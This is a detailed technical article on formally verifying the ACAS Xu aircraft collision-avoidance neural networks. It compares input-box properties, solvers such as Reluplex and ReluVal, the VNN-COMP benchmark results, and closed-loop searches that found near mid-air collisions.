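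If the grid angles are nine degrees (0.157 rad) apart, as in the open-source table, the φ3 box contains only one bearing (θ = 0) and one heading (ψ = π) from the table. A system that looks up the nearest grid point treats every bearing and heading in the box as these two values, so the table's answer for the whole box comes from one pair of angles.

The table can also be wrong. Julian and colleagues found that it often split its advisories, declaring the ownship clear of conflict (COC) in the middle of an encounter and then having to advise another turn. The designers changed the table's scores to reduce this. In two simulated encounters, the networks avoided a near mid-air collision that occurred with the table, once by advising a turn seven seconds earlier and once by advising a turn in the other direction. A difference between network and table is therefore worth investigating, but it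 doesn't prove that the network is wrong.

### One right advisory for a whole region

Unlike a table, which gives a separate answer for each point, a property applies one requirement to a whole region, so someone has to judge whether that requirement is right everywhere in it. Katz and colleagues could do this for the single-coloured areas on their map, because an expert can see why an intruder there warrants the advisory that the colour represents.

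Gopinath and colleagues searched for such regions automatically. They sorted the 2.66 million inputs into clusters of neighbouring points, then split any cluster that contained more than one advisory until none did. This produced 7,100 clusters with at least two inputs, and 146 single inputs. They then used Reluplex to check whether the network gives the same advisory throughout each of the 40 densest clusters, with a 12-hour limit per cluster. Reluplex proved this for 18 of them, and domain experts confirmed that these regions were safe.

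Each region in *DeepSafe* consists of the points whose differences from a central point, added up over all five sensor inputs, stay below a limit, so it is not a box. It can't be described one sensor input at a time, and its meaning comes instead from the table's advisories and from the experts who look at it afterwards. In six clusters, the solver found points with a different advisory. The developers of the networks advised looking only for points that share the intruder's heading and both speeds with nearby correct ones, so they did not treat every point alike, even in a region that looked uniform. Under this restriction, two of the six clusters had no counterexample.

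An expert can set one requirement for a whole box only if the same advisory, or group of advisories, is clearly right throughout it. Near the border between a left and a right turn, either may be acceptable, so a box that crosses the border has no single correct output. A requirement that seems obvious can also be wrong, as with φ2, which most of the networks violate.

### Cutting a box into smaller ones

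A box can carry a meaning over far more than five inputs. For example, a power station with a thousand gauges also has quantities with units, limits and experts who understand them. The small number of inputs matters for the computation.

Dividing the range of each of the five inputs into ten intervals gives 10⁵ = 100,000 cells. A network that takes a small image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and the same division gives 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, too many for any computer to list.

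Dividing all five inputs evenly still requires a lot of computation. Each of the 100,000 cells is 6,076 ft long in distance and 36 degrees wide in each angle, far too coarse for most questions about collisions. Covering the operating range of one network with boxes the size of φ3's would take about 40 million of them. At Reluplex's average of 11 minutes for φ3, checking the whole range would take more than 800 years. Solvers that divide the input space therefore split a box only where the result is still unclear.

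ReluVal does this with interval arithmetic, which computes each node's range from the ranges of its inputs. Wang and colleagues explain the method with a toy network that has two inputs, a distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5. One hidden node computes 2x + 3y and another computes x + y. Both values are always positive for these inputs, so the ReLUs don't change them. The output, a steering angle, is the first node minus the second, and the property requires it to be at most 20.

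- The first node ranges from 2·4 + 3·1 = 11 to 2·6 + 3·5 = 27, and the second from 5 to 11.
- The output therefore lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22. This doesn't prove the property, because 22 is more than 20.

The value 22 can never occur. The first node reaches 27 only if x = 6 and y = 5, while the second falls to 5 only if x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic ignores that both nodes receive the same inputs. Cutting the range of y in half reduces this error:

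| Range of y | First node | Second node | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 11 to 21 | 5 to 9 | 2 to 16 |
| 3 to 5 | 17 to 27 | 7 to 11 | 6 to 20 |

Together the two halves give a range of 2 to 20, which proves the property. The output is x + 2y, so its true range is 6 to 16. ReluVal finds this range without cuts by carrying formulas through the network, not just numbers. However, it has to drop a formula at any node that can be either positive or negative, so larger networks need both formulas and cuts.

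The same example shows why the number of inputs matters so much. However finely one cuts y, the computed range never gets narrower than 4 to 18, because x still appears in both nodes. Getting closer to 6 to 16 means cutting x as well, and the numbers of pieces then multiply. Wang and colleagues prove that with N pieces per input, the computed range is too wide by at most

2L·w / N,

where w is the width of the box and L is a constant that limits how fast the output range can grow with the input range. Doubling N halves this bound. With five inputs, that takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many cells, which a computer can often manage. With 784 inputs, it takes 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many.

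*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input splitting intractable for image classification for this reason. The usual alternative is to split on the nodes, as Reluplex does. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) splits on nodes because this works better on inputs with many dimensions. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 nodes and only five inputs, which makes splitting the inputs attractive.

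A solver also has to choose which input to cut next. A simple rule, according to *Closing the Loop* (2026), is to halve the input with the widest remaining range. For ACAS Xu, this makes sense only after the inputs are normalised, since widths of 300 ft and 0.12 rad are not comparable. A better rule also accounts for how strongly each input affects the output, and ReluVal uses a version of it. If the output only rises or only falls as one input increases, ReluVal checks just that input's two end values and does not cut it.

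Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex on all ten original properties. The table shows the total times for six of them.

| Property | Reluplex | ReluVal |
|---|---|---|
| φ2 (34 networks) | 34 h | 33 h |
| φ3 (42 networks) | 9.7 h | 5.3 h |
| φ6 | 61 h | 47 s |
| φ7 | over 24 h, unsolved | 2.6 h |
| φ9 | 32 h | 4.3 h |
| φ10 | 6.6 h | 11 s |

The gains vary enormously, and not all of them come from splitting the inputs. ReluVal can also process many pieces of a box in parallel because the pieces are independent, while Reluplex is hard to parallelize. Still, ReluVal took 2.6 hours on φ7, which covers its network's entire operating range, while an even division would take centuries.

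### Rounding the inputs to a grid

Jia and Rinard avoid reasoning about infinitely many inputs altogether. They place an extra layer in front of the network that rounds each input to the nearest value in the lookup table. For evenly spaced values, the rounded input is

q(x) = round((x − b) / s) · s + b,

where s is the spacing and b is one of the values. Distances are unevenly spaced in the table, so the layer looks up the nearest one. The network behind this layer can only ever receive a finite number of different inputs. To check a property, a program runs the network on all of those that fall in the box and compares the outputs with the requirement.

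They tested this on networks they trained themselves on a version of the open-source table. This version has 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and four for each speed, so there are 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs. Only 60 of them count towards φ9. The small network has five hidden layers of 50 nodes, and the large one has seven layers of 100.

| | Small network | Large network |
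|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, φ9 | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Rounded inputs, φ9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Rounded inputs, all 860,672 | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

The larger network makes ReluVal about 275 times slower, but running it on all 860,672 inputs takes only about twice as long as with the small one. One such run can check any number of properties, as long as each concerns the output for a single input. The original table has about 140 times as many points, so at the small network's speed, checking all 45 networks completely would take roughly a minute. The results are also exact if the program uses the same arithmetic as the aircraft, so the doubts about rounding errors that affect Reluplex don't arise.

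However, this method changes the network, and a proof about the rounded version does not hold for the original, because the original gives different scores between the grid points. Jia and Rinard argue that rounding is acceptable because the lookup table already works this way and performs well in simulations. But Julian and colleagues attribute their networks' advantage over the table in some encounters to smooth behaviour between grid points, which rounding removes.

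Jia and Rinard's definition requires a check to include every grid point to which some input in the box is rounded, even if that point lies outside the box. The φ9 box extends to θ = −0.4 rad, which falls between the table's bearings of −0.314 and −0.471. Their midpoint is −0.393, so bearings between −0.4 and −0.393 are rounded to −0.471, outside the box. The reported 60 inputs appear to leave out this third bearing. The box contains two bearings, one heading, two ownship speeds and three intruder speeds from the table, so 60 inputs would imply five distances (2 × 1 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60). The third bearing would add at least 30 inputs. Checking them would take almost no time, but without them the proof doesn't cover one edge of the box.

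### Where boxes do not fit encounters

The bounds on distance and bearing in an input box describe a sector of a ring around the ownship, not a rectangle. The sector widens with distance. For φ3, which bounds the bearing to ±0.06 rad, it extends 108 ft to either side at a distance of 1,800 ft and 3,646 ft at 60,760 ft.

Because a box bounds distance and bearing separately, some simple regions are hard to describe with a single box. Suppose a property covers every intruder within 500 ft of the line ahead of the ownship, from 1,500 ft out to the edge of the operating range. The bearing has to go up to 0.34 rad at the near end but only 0.008 rad at the far end. A single box with the larger angle would extend about 20,000 ft to either side at the far end, and one with the smaller angle would cover only 12 ft to either side at the near end. A row of shorter boxes, each with its own angle, fits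 the region much better.

Angles cause a different problem because they wrap around. Intruder headings of π and −π are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input range. The φ3 condition ψ ≥ 3.10 covers headings within 2.4 degrees of exactly opposite, but only on one side. It omits the mirror-image headings, from −π to −3.10, although the box includes bearings on both sides of the nose. φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10 also cover only one side, the one next to −π. A second box can cover the missing headings, just as φ6 uses a second box for the bearing.

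The jump also affects the network, since two almost identical encounters can produce very different inputs. Bak and Tran suspect that this led to one of the near mid-air collisions they found. Designers could remove the jump by giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead, but the boxes would then be harder to read. They would also include pairs of values that don't correspond to any angle, because the squares of an angle's sine and cosine must add up to one.

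Some inputs lose their meaning when another input is zero. Bearing is undefined at zero distance, which the boxes of φ7 and φ8 allow. Heading (ψ) has a similar problem when the intruder's speed is zero, which the boxes of φ1, φ2, φ5, φ6, φ7 and φ9 allow. In the formulas that Julian and colleagues use for the relative motion of the aircraft, the intruder's speed multiplies the sine and cosine of ψ, so at zero speed the heading has no effect. The network still receives a value for ψ and may give different advisories for different values, even though the encounter is the same. If heading means the direction of the nose, a hovering helicopter could enter or leave the φ5 box by turning on the spot.

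A box contains every combination of its values, including ones that rarely occur. φ6 applies when τ is zero, so both aircraft are at about the same height, and it allows the full range of both speeds. Its box therefore includes an ownship at 59 knots and an intruder at 711 knots. Each speed is possible for some aircraft, but the pair is very unlikely because an aircraft that flies at 59 knots normally stays low, where 711 knots is faster than sound.

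An engineer can exclude some of these combinations with an extra condition. Besides bounds, Reluplex accepts linear conditions such as "the ownship is at least 200 ft/s faster than the intruder". A condition on the predicted miss distance is not linear, but with only five inputs, a program can cut the box into small cells, compute the range of miss distances in each, and discard the cells where no encounter meets the condition. This would be infeasible with 784 inputs. Even with five, someone who knows the aircraft has to decide which states are impossible, because the solver contains no model of flight and searches every point it is given.

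## What was done with the counterexamples?

In 2017 Katz and colleagues ran 171 checks, one for each pairing of a property with a network it applies to. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and timed out in five.

| Property | Networks | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 h |
| φ2 | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 h |
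| φ3 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 h |
| φ4 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 h |
| φ5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 h |
| φ6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 h |
| φ7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| φ8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 h |
| φ9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 h |
| φ10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 h |

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violate φ2 and one violates φ8. Katz and colleagues accepted the φ2 violations and planned to retrain the network that violated φ8. They did not argue in either case that real aircraft could not produce the input, although they could have for φ2, since every ownship in the φ2 input box flies at 678 knots or more.

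### Accepting the φ2 violations

φ2 requires only that "clear of conflict" (COC) not be the worst advisory for a distant, much slower intruder. Katz and colleagues consider the violations acceptable because the networks strongly favour the advisory they gave a second earlier. A network that has been advising a turn may therefore go on advising it however far away the intruder is.

The tendency to repeat the previous advisory explains only part of the violation. If the system has been advising a strong left turn, this tendency explains why strong left has the best score, but COC could still come second. The network violates φ2 only if it ranks COC below all four turns, including a strong right turn, which reverses the current one, and a preference for the previous advisory doesn't explain that ranking.

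The position of the intruder might. The φ2 box leaves both angles free, so it includes an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the ownship. At the highest closing speed in the box, the two aircraft meet after

55,948 / (1,200 + 60) ≈ 44 s.

If the aircraft are at the same height, a network could reasonably rank COC last, because a turn in either direction would avoid the intruder. The same ranking makes no sense for an intruder directly behind, because the ownship is at least 19 times as fast. The bearing in each counterexample would help distinguish the two cases, but the published results list only verdicts and running times.

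A solver can stop at the first counterexample it finds, and a good explanation for that input may not fit the other counterexamples in the box. Some tools can find them all. NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, can compute the complete set of counterexamples for a network, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. An engineer who wants to accept a violation needs the complete set, since accepting the violation means accepting every input that causes it.

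### Retraining after the φ8 violation

φ8 allows N(2,9) only to continue a weak left turn or to give COC, and Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither.

Katz and colleagues report that the network's output for this input was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and retraining was meant to remove it. The case for a fault is much stronger here than for φ2, because both the table and the simulations support it. The reply to the φ2 violations includes no comparison with the table.

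Unlike accepting a violation, retraining changes the network's weights, which invalidates every earlier proof about that network. φ1 to φ4 apply to N(2,9) as well as φ8, and repeating all five checks would take about 15 hours at the average running times of 2017. The φ8 check has to cover the whole box again, because a retrained network may give the right advisory for the old counterexample and a wrong one somewhere else.

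### Counterexamples near a single input

Katz and colleagues also tested a different kind of claim, local robustness. They picked five arbitrary inputs to one of the networks and checked whether the advisory stays the same when each of an input's five values changes by at most δ. For three of the inputs, Reluplex found no change of advisory at δ = 0.1, the largest value tested. For the other two, it found counterexamples at δ = 0.05 but none at 0.025.

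The values of δ almost certainly refer to normalised inputs, since a change of 0.05 ft would be negligible. With the constants given earlier, δ = 0.05 corresponds to about 3,000 ft of distance, 18 degrees in each angle, 55 ft/s of ownship speed and 60 ft/s of intruder speed. An intruder that is 3,000 ft closer and 18 degrees further to the left may well require a different advisory, so a counterexample to local robustness does not by itself show a fault in the network. Katz and colleagues say that the acceptable δ must be set separately for each input.

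### How DeepSafe filtered its counterexamples

DeepSafe sorts inputs into clusters with a single advisory and is meant to avoid this problem by searching only where the advisory should not change. It still produced counterexamples that might not be faults, so Gopinath and colleagues asked the networks' developers which ones to count as faults.

The clusters depend on 2.66 million inputs with known advisories. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) explain that domain experts listed important values for each of the five input variables. The researchers ran the network on every combination of these values and had the resulting advisories verified. The known advisories are therefore the network's own verified outputs, and a counterexample is a point where the network gives a different advisory from the verified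 one nearby.

For each of the 40 densest clusters, the search went as follows.

- The researchers took the average distance of the cluster's points from its centre as the radius, rather than the distance of the farthest point. This keeps the search away from the edge, where another advisory may be correct.
- For each of the four advisories that differ from the cluster's own, Reluplex looked for a point within the radius where the network prefers that advisory to the cluster's.
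- If Reluplex ruled out all four, the cluster counted as safe.

| Outcome | Clusters |
|---|---|
| All four other advisories ruled out | 18 |
| Some ruled out, timeout for the rest | 9 |
| Timeout for all four | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These outcomes add up to 36, and Gopinath and colleagues do not account for the other four clusters.

Even the 18 proofs each cover only part of a cluster. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters by straight-line distance, which Reluplex cannot handle because it involves squares. For the Reluplex search, they instead limited the sum of the differences over the five inputs. The resulting region has only about 5% of the volume of a five-dimensional ball with the same radius, and they acknowledge that such a proof holds only for the part of the cluster that Reluplex searched.

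For the six clusters with counterexamples, the developers' criterion was that a valid one shares the intruder's heading (ψ) and both speeds with nearby correct inputs. The researchers then repeated the search on two slices through each cluster, with ψ and both speeds fixed. In the first slice, these three had the values at the cluster's centre. In the second, they had the combination that occurs most often among the cluster's points. The second slice does not pass through the centre, so its radius has to be smaller to stay inside the cluster. If d is the distance between the slices and r the original radius, Pythagoras' theorem gives

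r′ = √(r² − d²).

Four of the six clusters had counterexamples in at least one of their two slices. The experts confirmed that these counterexamples were valid, but described them as short-range or border cases and did not consider them interesting or crucial. Păsăreanu and colleagues described the same study a year later and called the counterexamples "adversarial examples of interest".

Some of the published counterexamples look more serious than others. In some, the network advises a strong turn to one side when the cluster's advisory is a strong turn to the other, which may be harmless near the border between the two advisories. In another, the network advises an unnecessary strong right turn when the correct advisory is COC.

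The developers' criterion is not based on what aircraft can do, since an intruder whose heading lies between two of the experts' values is just as possible as one whose heading matches a value exactly. Gopinath and colleagues say only that the criterion guides the search towards counterexamples that are likely to be valid. A plausible reason for using it is that it simplifies the comparison, because if heading and speeds are the same, only the intruder's position can explain a change of advisory.

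The slices also implement the criterion only roughly. The centre of a cluster is an average, so its heading and speeds may not match those of any input with a known advisory. The second slice uses a combination that occurs in the cluster, but the cluster may contain many others that neither slice covers. The result for the two clusters therefore does not rule out valid counterexamples in them. The counterexamples from the first search are still real outputs of the network, whether or not they meet the criterion.

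### Five responses to a violation

After a solver finds a counterexample, an engineer can change the network, the input set or the requirement, or leave all three unchanged.

| Response | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the violation | nothing; the property remains false | φ2 |
| Retrain | the network, so earlier proofs lapse | φ8 |
| Narrow the box | the bounds on single inputs | an ownship speed limit that fits the aircraft |
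| Add a constraint | the inputs that count, through an extra condition | DeepSafe's slices |
| Weaken the property | the requirement on the output | ruling out only some wrong advisories |

DeepSafe also offers an example of the last response. Păsăreanu and colleagues report proofs for 177 regions of the ACAS Xu network. In 125 of them the network never gives a wrong advisory, while in the other 52 the proof rules out only particular wrong advisories. The weaker result can still be useful, for example if it shows that the network never advises a turn towards the intruder, even though it may choose a weak turn instead of a strong one.

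Narrowing the box is the most tempting response because it takes little effort and always works eventually. In an invented example based on φ3, whose bearing runs from −0.06 to 0.06 rad, a solver finds a counterexample at 0.058 rad. The engineer lowers the limit to 0.057 rad, and the solver finds another counterexample at 0.05 rad. After a few more rounds, the solver proves the property for bearings up to 0.04 rad.

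The final proof is correct, but its bounds now describe where the network happens to work. At a distance of 1,800 ft, the original limit of 0.06 rad allows the intruder to be up to 108 ft to either side of the ownship's path, and the new limit allows 72 ft. No pilot would treat an intruder 100 ft off the path differently from one 70 ft off. A reader who sees only the final box would assume it describes an encounter and could not know that the network fails just outside it.

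Good reasons to narrow a box can usually be stated before anyone runs a solver. An operator whose drone cannot exceed 250 knots can leave out all higher ownship speeds, whatever the network does there. For such a drone, the φ2 box would be empty and its 35 violations would not matter. The reason is the aircraft's speed limit, which another engineer could check without looking at the network.

If the excluded inputs can occur in flight, the system needs another way to handle them. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that their proofs are conditional, and propose run-time guards that detect inputs outside the proved regions and trigger a fail-safe action. It is hard to say what that action would be for collision avoidance. A car can often brake, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and either turning or flying straight may lead to a collision.

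Adding a constraint carries the same risk as narrowing the box and can remove even more. DeepSafe's slices fix three of the five inputs, so each slice is two-dimensional, and a proof over it covers none of the cluster's five-dimensional volume. This did little harm in DeepSafe because Gopinath and colleagues reported the original violations along with the filtered ones, which lets readers judge the filter for themselves.

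### From ten properties to a benchmark

The ACAS Xu properties became widely known through VNN-COMP, which checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. That is 186 checks (4 × 45 + 6), compared with 171 in the original paper.

The 15 additional checks cover combinations that Katz and colleagues had left out. Property φ2 now also applies to the nine networks for a previous advisory of COC, and φ3 and φ4 now also apply to N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9). According to Brix and colleagues, the organisers took this change from later work by the original authors. The exclusions were easy to drop because the original paper lists the excluded networks without giving a reason.

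In a competition, a counterexample is valid if it lies in the box and the network's output violates the property. The organisers check this by running the network on the submitted input. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The score doesn't depend on whether a violation would matter in flight, and it doesn't need to, because the purpose is to compare solvers.

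In 2023 each check had a time limit of 116 seconds.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 138 | 46 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 137 | 45 | 0 |
| Marabou | 135 | 46 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 46 | 1 |
| NNV | 68 | 27 | 0 |

nnenum settled all 186 checks, including φ7, on which Reluplex had timed out, and four other tools settled at least 181. The benchmark therefore no longer separates the leading tools very well. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still lists ACAS Xu among its benchmarks, but nnenum came sixth of seven tools in the overall ranking. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

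If the 2017 verdicts are all correct, 35 of the 47 violations are of φ2, and Katz and colleagues had already judged those acceptable. A reader who sees in the competition results that about a quarter of the ACAS Xu checks fail could easily conclude that the networks are dangerous, because the results don't indicate that the developers had looked at most of these failures and decided to leave them alone.

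### Are the violations on the added networks faults?

*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists the verdict for each check by number. Checks 96, 97 and 98 are violations, while the neighbouring checks are proofs. If the numbering starts at zero and covers the properties in order, with 45 networks each, these three are φ3 on N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9). This agrees with the MathWorks tests, in which φ3 failed for exactly these networks.

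These three are probably not faults, since the aircraft pass each other long before they lose vertical separation. The same applies to φ4 on these networks, where the ownship passes the intruder within nine seconds.

A comparison with the other networks supports this view. Twelve networks have the same three values of τ but a turn as the previous advisory, and φ3 holds for all of them. The encounters are identical, so only the previous advisory can account for the difference. This fits the tendency Katz and colleagues describe for the networks to repeat the previous advisory, whether it was a turn or COC. If this tendency explains the difference, the three violations are no more of a fault than the φ2 violations that the developers accepted. φ3 may also hold for the twelve networks more because they repeat turns than because they respond to the intruder, which would make the proofs weaker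 evidence of good avoidance than they appear.

The added φ2 checks are harder to dismiss, because the explanation that Katz and colleagues gave for the original 35 violations cannot apply to them. In the 2025 results, check 45 is a proof and checks 46 and 47 are violations. With the same numbering, these are φ2 on N(1,1), N(1,2) and N(1,3). The previous advisory is COC in all three, so a network that tends to repeat the previous advisory should give COC a good score. N(1,2) and N(1,3) instead rank COC last for at least one input.

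These two violations may be harmless. N(1,2) and N(1,3) apply when the aircraft will lose vertical separation in one and five seconds, respectively, so an intruder straight ahead could be at the ownship's height long before the two meet. Any turn might then be better than none. If the intruder in the counterexamples is behind the ownship or flying away to one side, the violations are faults. An engineer would have to inspect the inputs to find out, but the verdict "SAT" is the same for all 47 violations and gives no reason to do so.

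### φ2 with the opposite meaning

A property can also change when a later paper rewords it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, describe φ2 as requiring that COC not be the optimal action, and call an output unsafe if COC has the lowest score. The original property forbids COC from having the highest score. The new wording would forbid the network from declaring the ownship clear of a distant, much slower intruder, even though that declaration is usually correct.

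Their method estimates how likely a network is to satisfy a property when its inputs follow a normal distribution. It divides the input space into small boxes and tries to prove for each one that every input in it satisfies the property, or that every input violates it. The probabilities of the boxes then give a lower and an upper bound:

lower bound = total probability of the satisfying boxes,

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the violating boxes.

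The difference between the two is the probability of the undecided boxes. The table shows results for three of the nine networks tested.

| Network | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| N(1,6) | 98.5% | 100% |
| N(3,1) | 92.3% | 97.2% |
| N(4,7) | 91.3% | 97.9% |

Judging by the figures, the error seems to be only in the wording, and the calculation probably used the original condition. N(1,6) is the network for a previous advisory of COC and 40 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. If "safe" meant that COC is not the best advisory, this network would advise a turn in at least 98.5% of cases, even though the ownship has been flying straight and the intruder is nine nautical miles away and almost stationary. That is very unlikely for a network that tends to repeat its previous advisory. Checking the published code could confirm which condition the calculation used.

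On that reading, Li and colleagues estimate how common the φ2 violations are, which the 2017 verdicts did not show. For N(3,1), between 2.8% and 7.7% of inputs violate the property under their distribution. A share this small would fit the idea that COC comes last mainly when the intruder is almost straight ahead, but the bounds do not show where in the box the violations lie. For N(1,6), one of the networks that the original φ2 excluded, the violation rate is at most 1.5%.

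## Does a proof over a box show that the aircraft will not collide?

A proof over a box does not rule out a collision, because it concerns a single advisory, while a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. For example, φ5 requires N(1,1) to advise a strong right turn when an oncoming intruder is close on the left. A second later the system uses N(5,1), the network for a previous advisory of strong right, and none of the ten original properties would prevent that network from reversing the turn.

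In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer, who had both co-written *Reluplex*, call such properties "sanity checks" that do not guarantee safety over time. The ten properties have nevertheless remained the benchmark, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still lists them in the same 186 checks.

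Counterexamples have the opposite problem, because the aircraft may never reach the state that a solver finds. N(1,1) is in use only if the system declared the ownship clear of conflict (COC) one second earlier. In the φ5 box, the intruder is at most 400 ft away and the closing speed is at most 800 ft/s, so one second earlier the intruder was oncoming and at most 1,200 ft away. A wrong advisory in this box would matter only if the system had already failed by declaring COC at that distance, or if the sensors had detected the intruder very late.

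The φ2 violations are similar. Most occur in the networks used after a turn advisory, in a ring at the outer edge of the operating range. Every encounter enters that ring from outside with a previous advisory of COC, and an ownship flying straight at the intruder crosses the ring in about four seconds. The system would use the violating networks there only if it advised a turn during that crossing, or if the aircraft passed back out through the ring after an earlier turn. Only a closed-loop analysis can determine whether either ever happens.

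### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the 45 networks keep the aircraft apart under all operating conditions. They made these assumptions:

- The sensors have no error.
- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps its speed and follows each advisory exactly and at once. COC means that it flies straight.
- The encounter begins more than 60,760 ft apart, with COC as the previous advisory.
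- Either the aircraft are at the same height throughout, so τ stays at zero, or τ falls by one every second.
- The distance counts only once a second, when the system gives an advisory.

Most of these conditions make the system's task easier than it would be in flight. A proof of safety therefore covers only ideal encounters, though a collision under such conditions is a serious finding.

Bak and Tran work backwards from near mid-air collisions (NMACs) rather than forwards from every possible beginning of an encounter, which would be an enormous set. At an NMAC the ownship is within 500 ft of the intruder, so the positions to consider fill only a small circle.

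If the turn rate is constant for a second, a fixed matrix converts the aircraft's old positions and velocities into the new ones, and its inverse recovers the old ones exactly. Working backwards through a network is much harder because no simple formula gives all the inputs that lead to a certain advisory. Bak and Tran therefore use state quantisation, rounding the aircraft's relative position, the ownship's heading and both speeds to a grid before computing the network's inputs. A single run of the network then gives the advisory for a whole grid cell. Jia and Rinard had similarly rounded the network's inputs, but only to check open-loop properties.

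The coarsest grid had steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. It divides the NMACs into

Combining 4 positions, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for τ gives 1,267,200 partitions.

For each partition, the search goes as follows.

1. Compute the set of states one second earlier, given the advisory that the ownship was following.
2. Run each of the five networks that could have been in use on every grid cell in that set. Keep the cells where a network gives the required advisory and drop the rest.
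3. Repeat this from the remaining cells. If none remain, the system cannot reach this partition. If a cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, the search has found a path from the start of an encounter to an NMAC.

Rounding changes the system, so a path of this kind might not exist in the original one. The program therefore replays the encounter with the original networks. If no NMAC occurs, it halves the grid steps one after another and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this procedure eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds an NMAC in the original one. As with Jia and Rinard's method, the safety proof covers only the rounded system.

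### Four collisions in the original system

The proof failed almost immediately. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find NMACs that also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four cases, the last two from later searches over restricted speeds. Readers can also use the published starting states to calculate how close the aircraft would have come if neither had turned.

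| Case | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Closest distance without turns | Final distance with the advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early turn | 83 kn | 660 kn | 490 ft | 309 ft |
| Tail chase | 68 kn | 652 kn | 4,260 ft | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship | 571 kn | 710 kn | 4,740 ft | 499 ft |
| Slower intruder | 66 kn | 231 kn | 75 ft | 471 ft |

In the tail chase, both aircraft are at the same height and a very fast intruder approaches from behind on the left. The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path, but the network advises a weak right turn at a distance of about 54,500 ft and keeps the ownship turning right for almost all of the next minute. This turns the ownship through 88 degrees, back into the intruder's path. Without the system, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 ft apart.

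Bak and Tran use this case to criticise the usual measure of risk, which compares the number of NMACs with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

The calculation suggests that the fast-ownship case is another example. The aircraft start at different heights and lose vertical separation after 75 seconds. In straight flight they would have passed each other about 36 seconds before that. The turns instead brought them within 500 ft of each other when their heights met, by a margin of only about a foot and a half.

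In this case, the trace changes networks at τ = 55 and τ = 35, apparently a few seconds too early, because Bak and Tran list a τ value of 50 instead of 40. This may not alter the outcome, since the advisory was weak right both before and after each change. It cannot affect the three cases where τ is always zero.

In the early-turn case, the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range. Judging by the geometry, the problem appears to be that the ownship turned too far. A right turn of ten degrees followed by straight flight would have led to a miss distance of more than 900 ft. The network chose the correct direction but kept the ownship turning through 102 degrees, until it was flying just ahead of the intruder in almost the same direction. Bak and Tran suggest instead that the ownship is too slow to escape and that a longer range might help. Their other suggestion, an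 additional "do not turn" advisory, would fit this problem better.

The case with the slower intruder lasts 159 seconds. The aircraft are at the same height and on a collision course, and the network advises a weak left turn for 86 seconds. As the ownship turns, the intruder's bearing shifts toward the ownship's tail. At a distance of 4,852 ft, the intruder crosses from just right of the tail to just left of it, and θ jumps from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees. The bearing has changed by only 1.3 degrees, but the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Sixteen seconds later, the aircraft are 471 ft apart.

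Bak and Tran call the jump in θ a strong candidate for the cause of the NMAC. Other causes are possible, because θ makes the same jump in the other three cases without changing the advisory. When the advisory switched, the intruder was almost directly behind and flying in almost the same direction. Turning left or right may be equally good in that position, so a border between left and right turns could lie there even without the jump.

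### Where Bak and Tran could prove safety

Most of the NMACs involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the ownship to high speeds. They proved that the rounded system never reaches an NMAC when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The finer grid, with steps of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, required 3.7 million partitions and took about 32 minutes. The proof failed again at 950 to 1,000 ft/s, and a further search found the fast-ownship case in the table.

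This proof is of little use to operators of unmanned aircraft. The speed range begins at 592 knots, which is far too fast for the propeller-driven Ikhana and about three times the 200-knot limit of one radar class in the FAA's draft order. By contrast, the slower-intruder case has a plausible pair of aircraft, a small drone at 66 knots and a turboprop at 231 knots.

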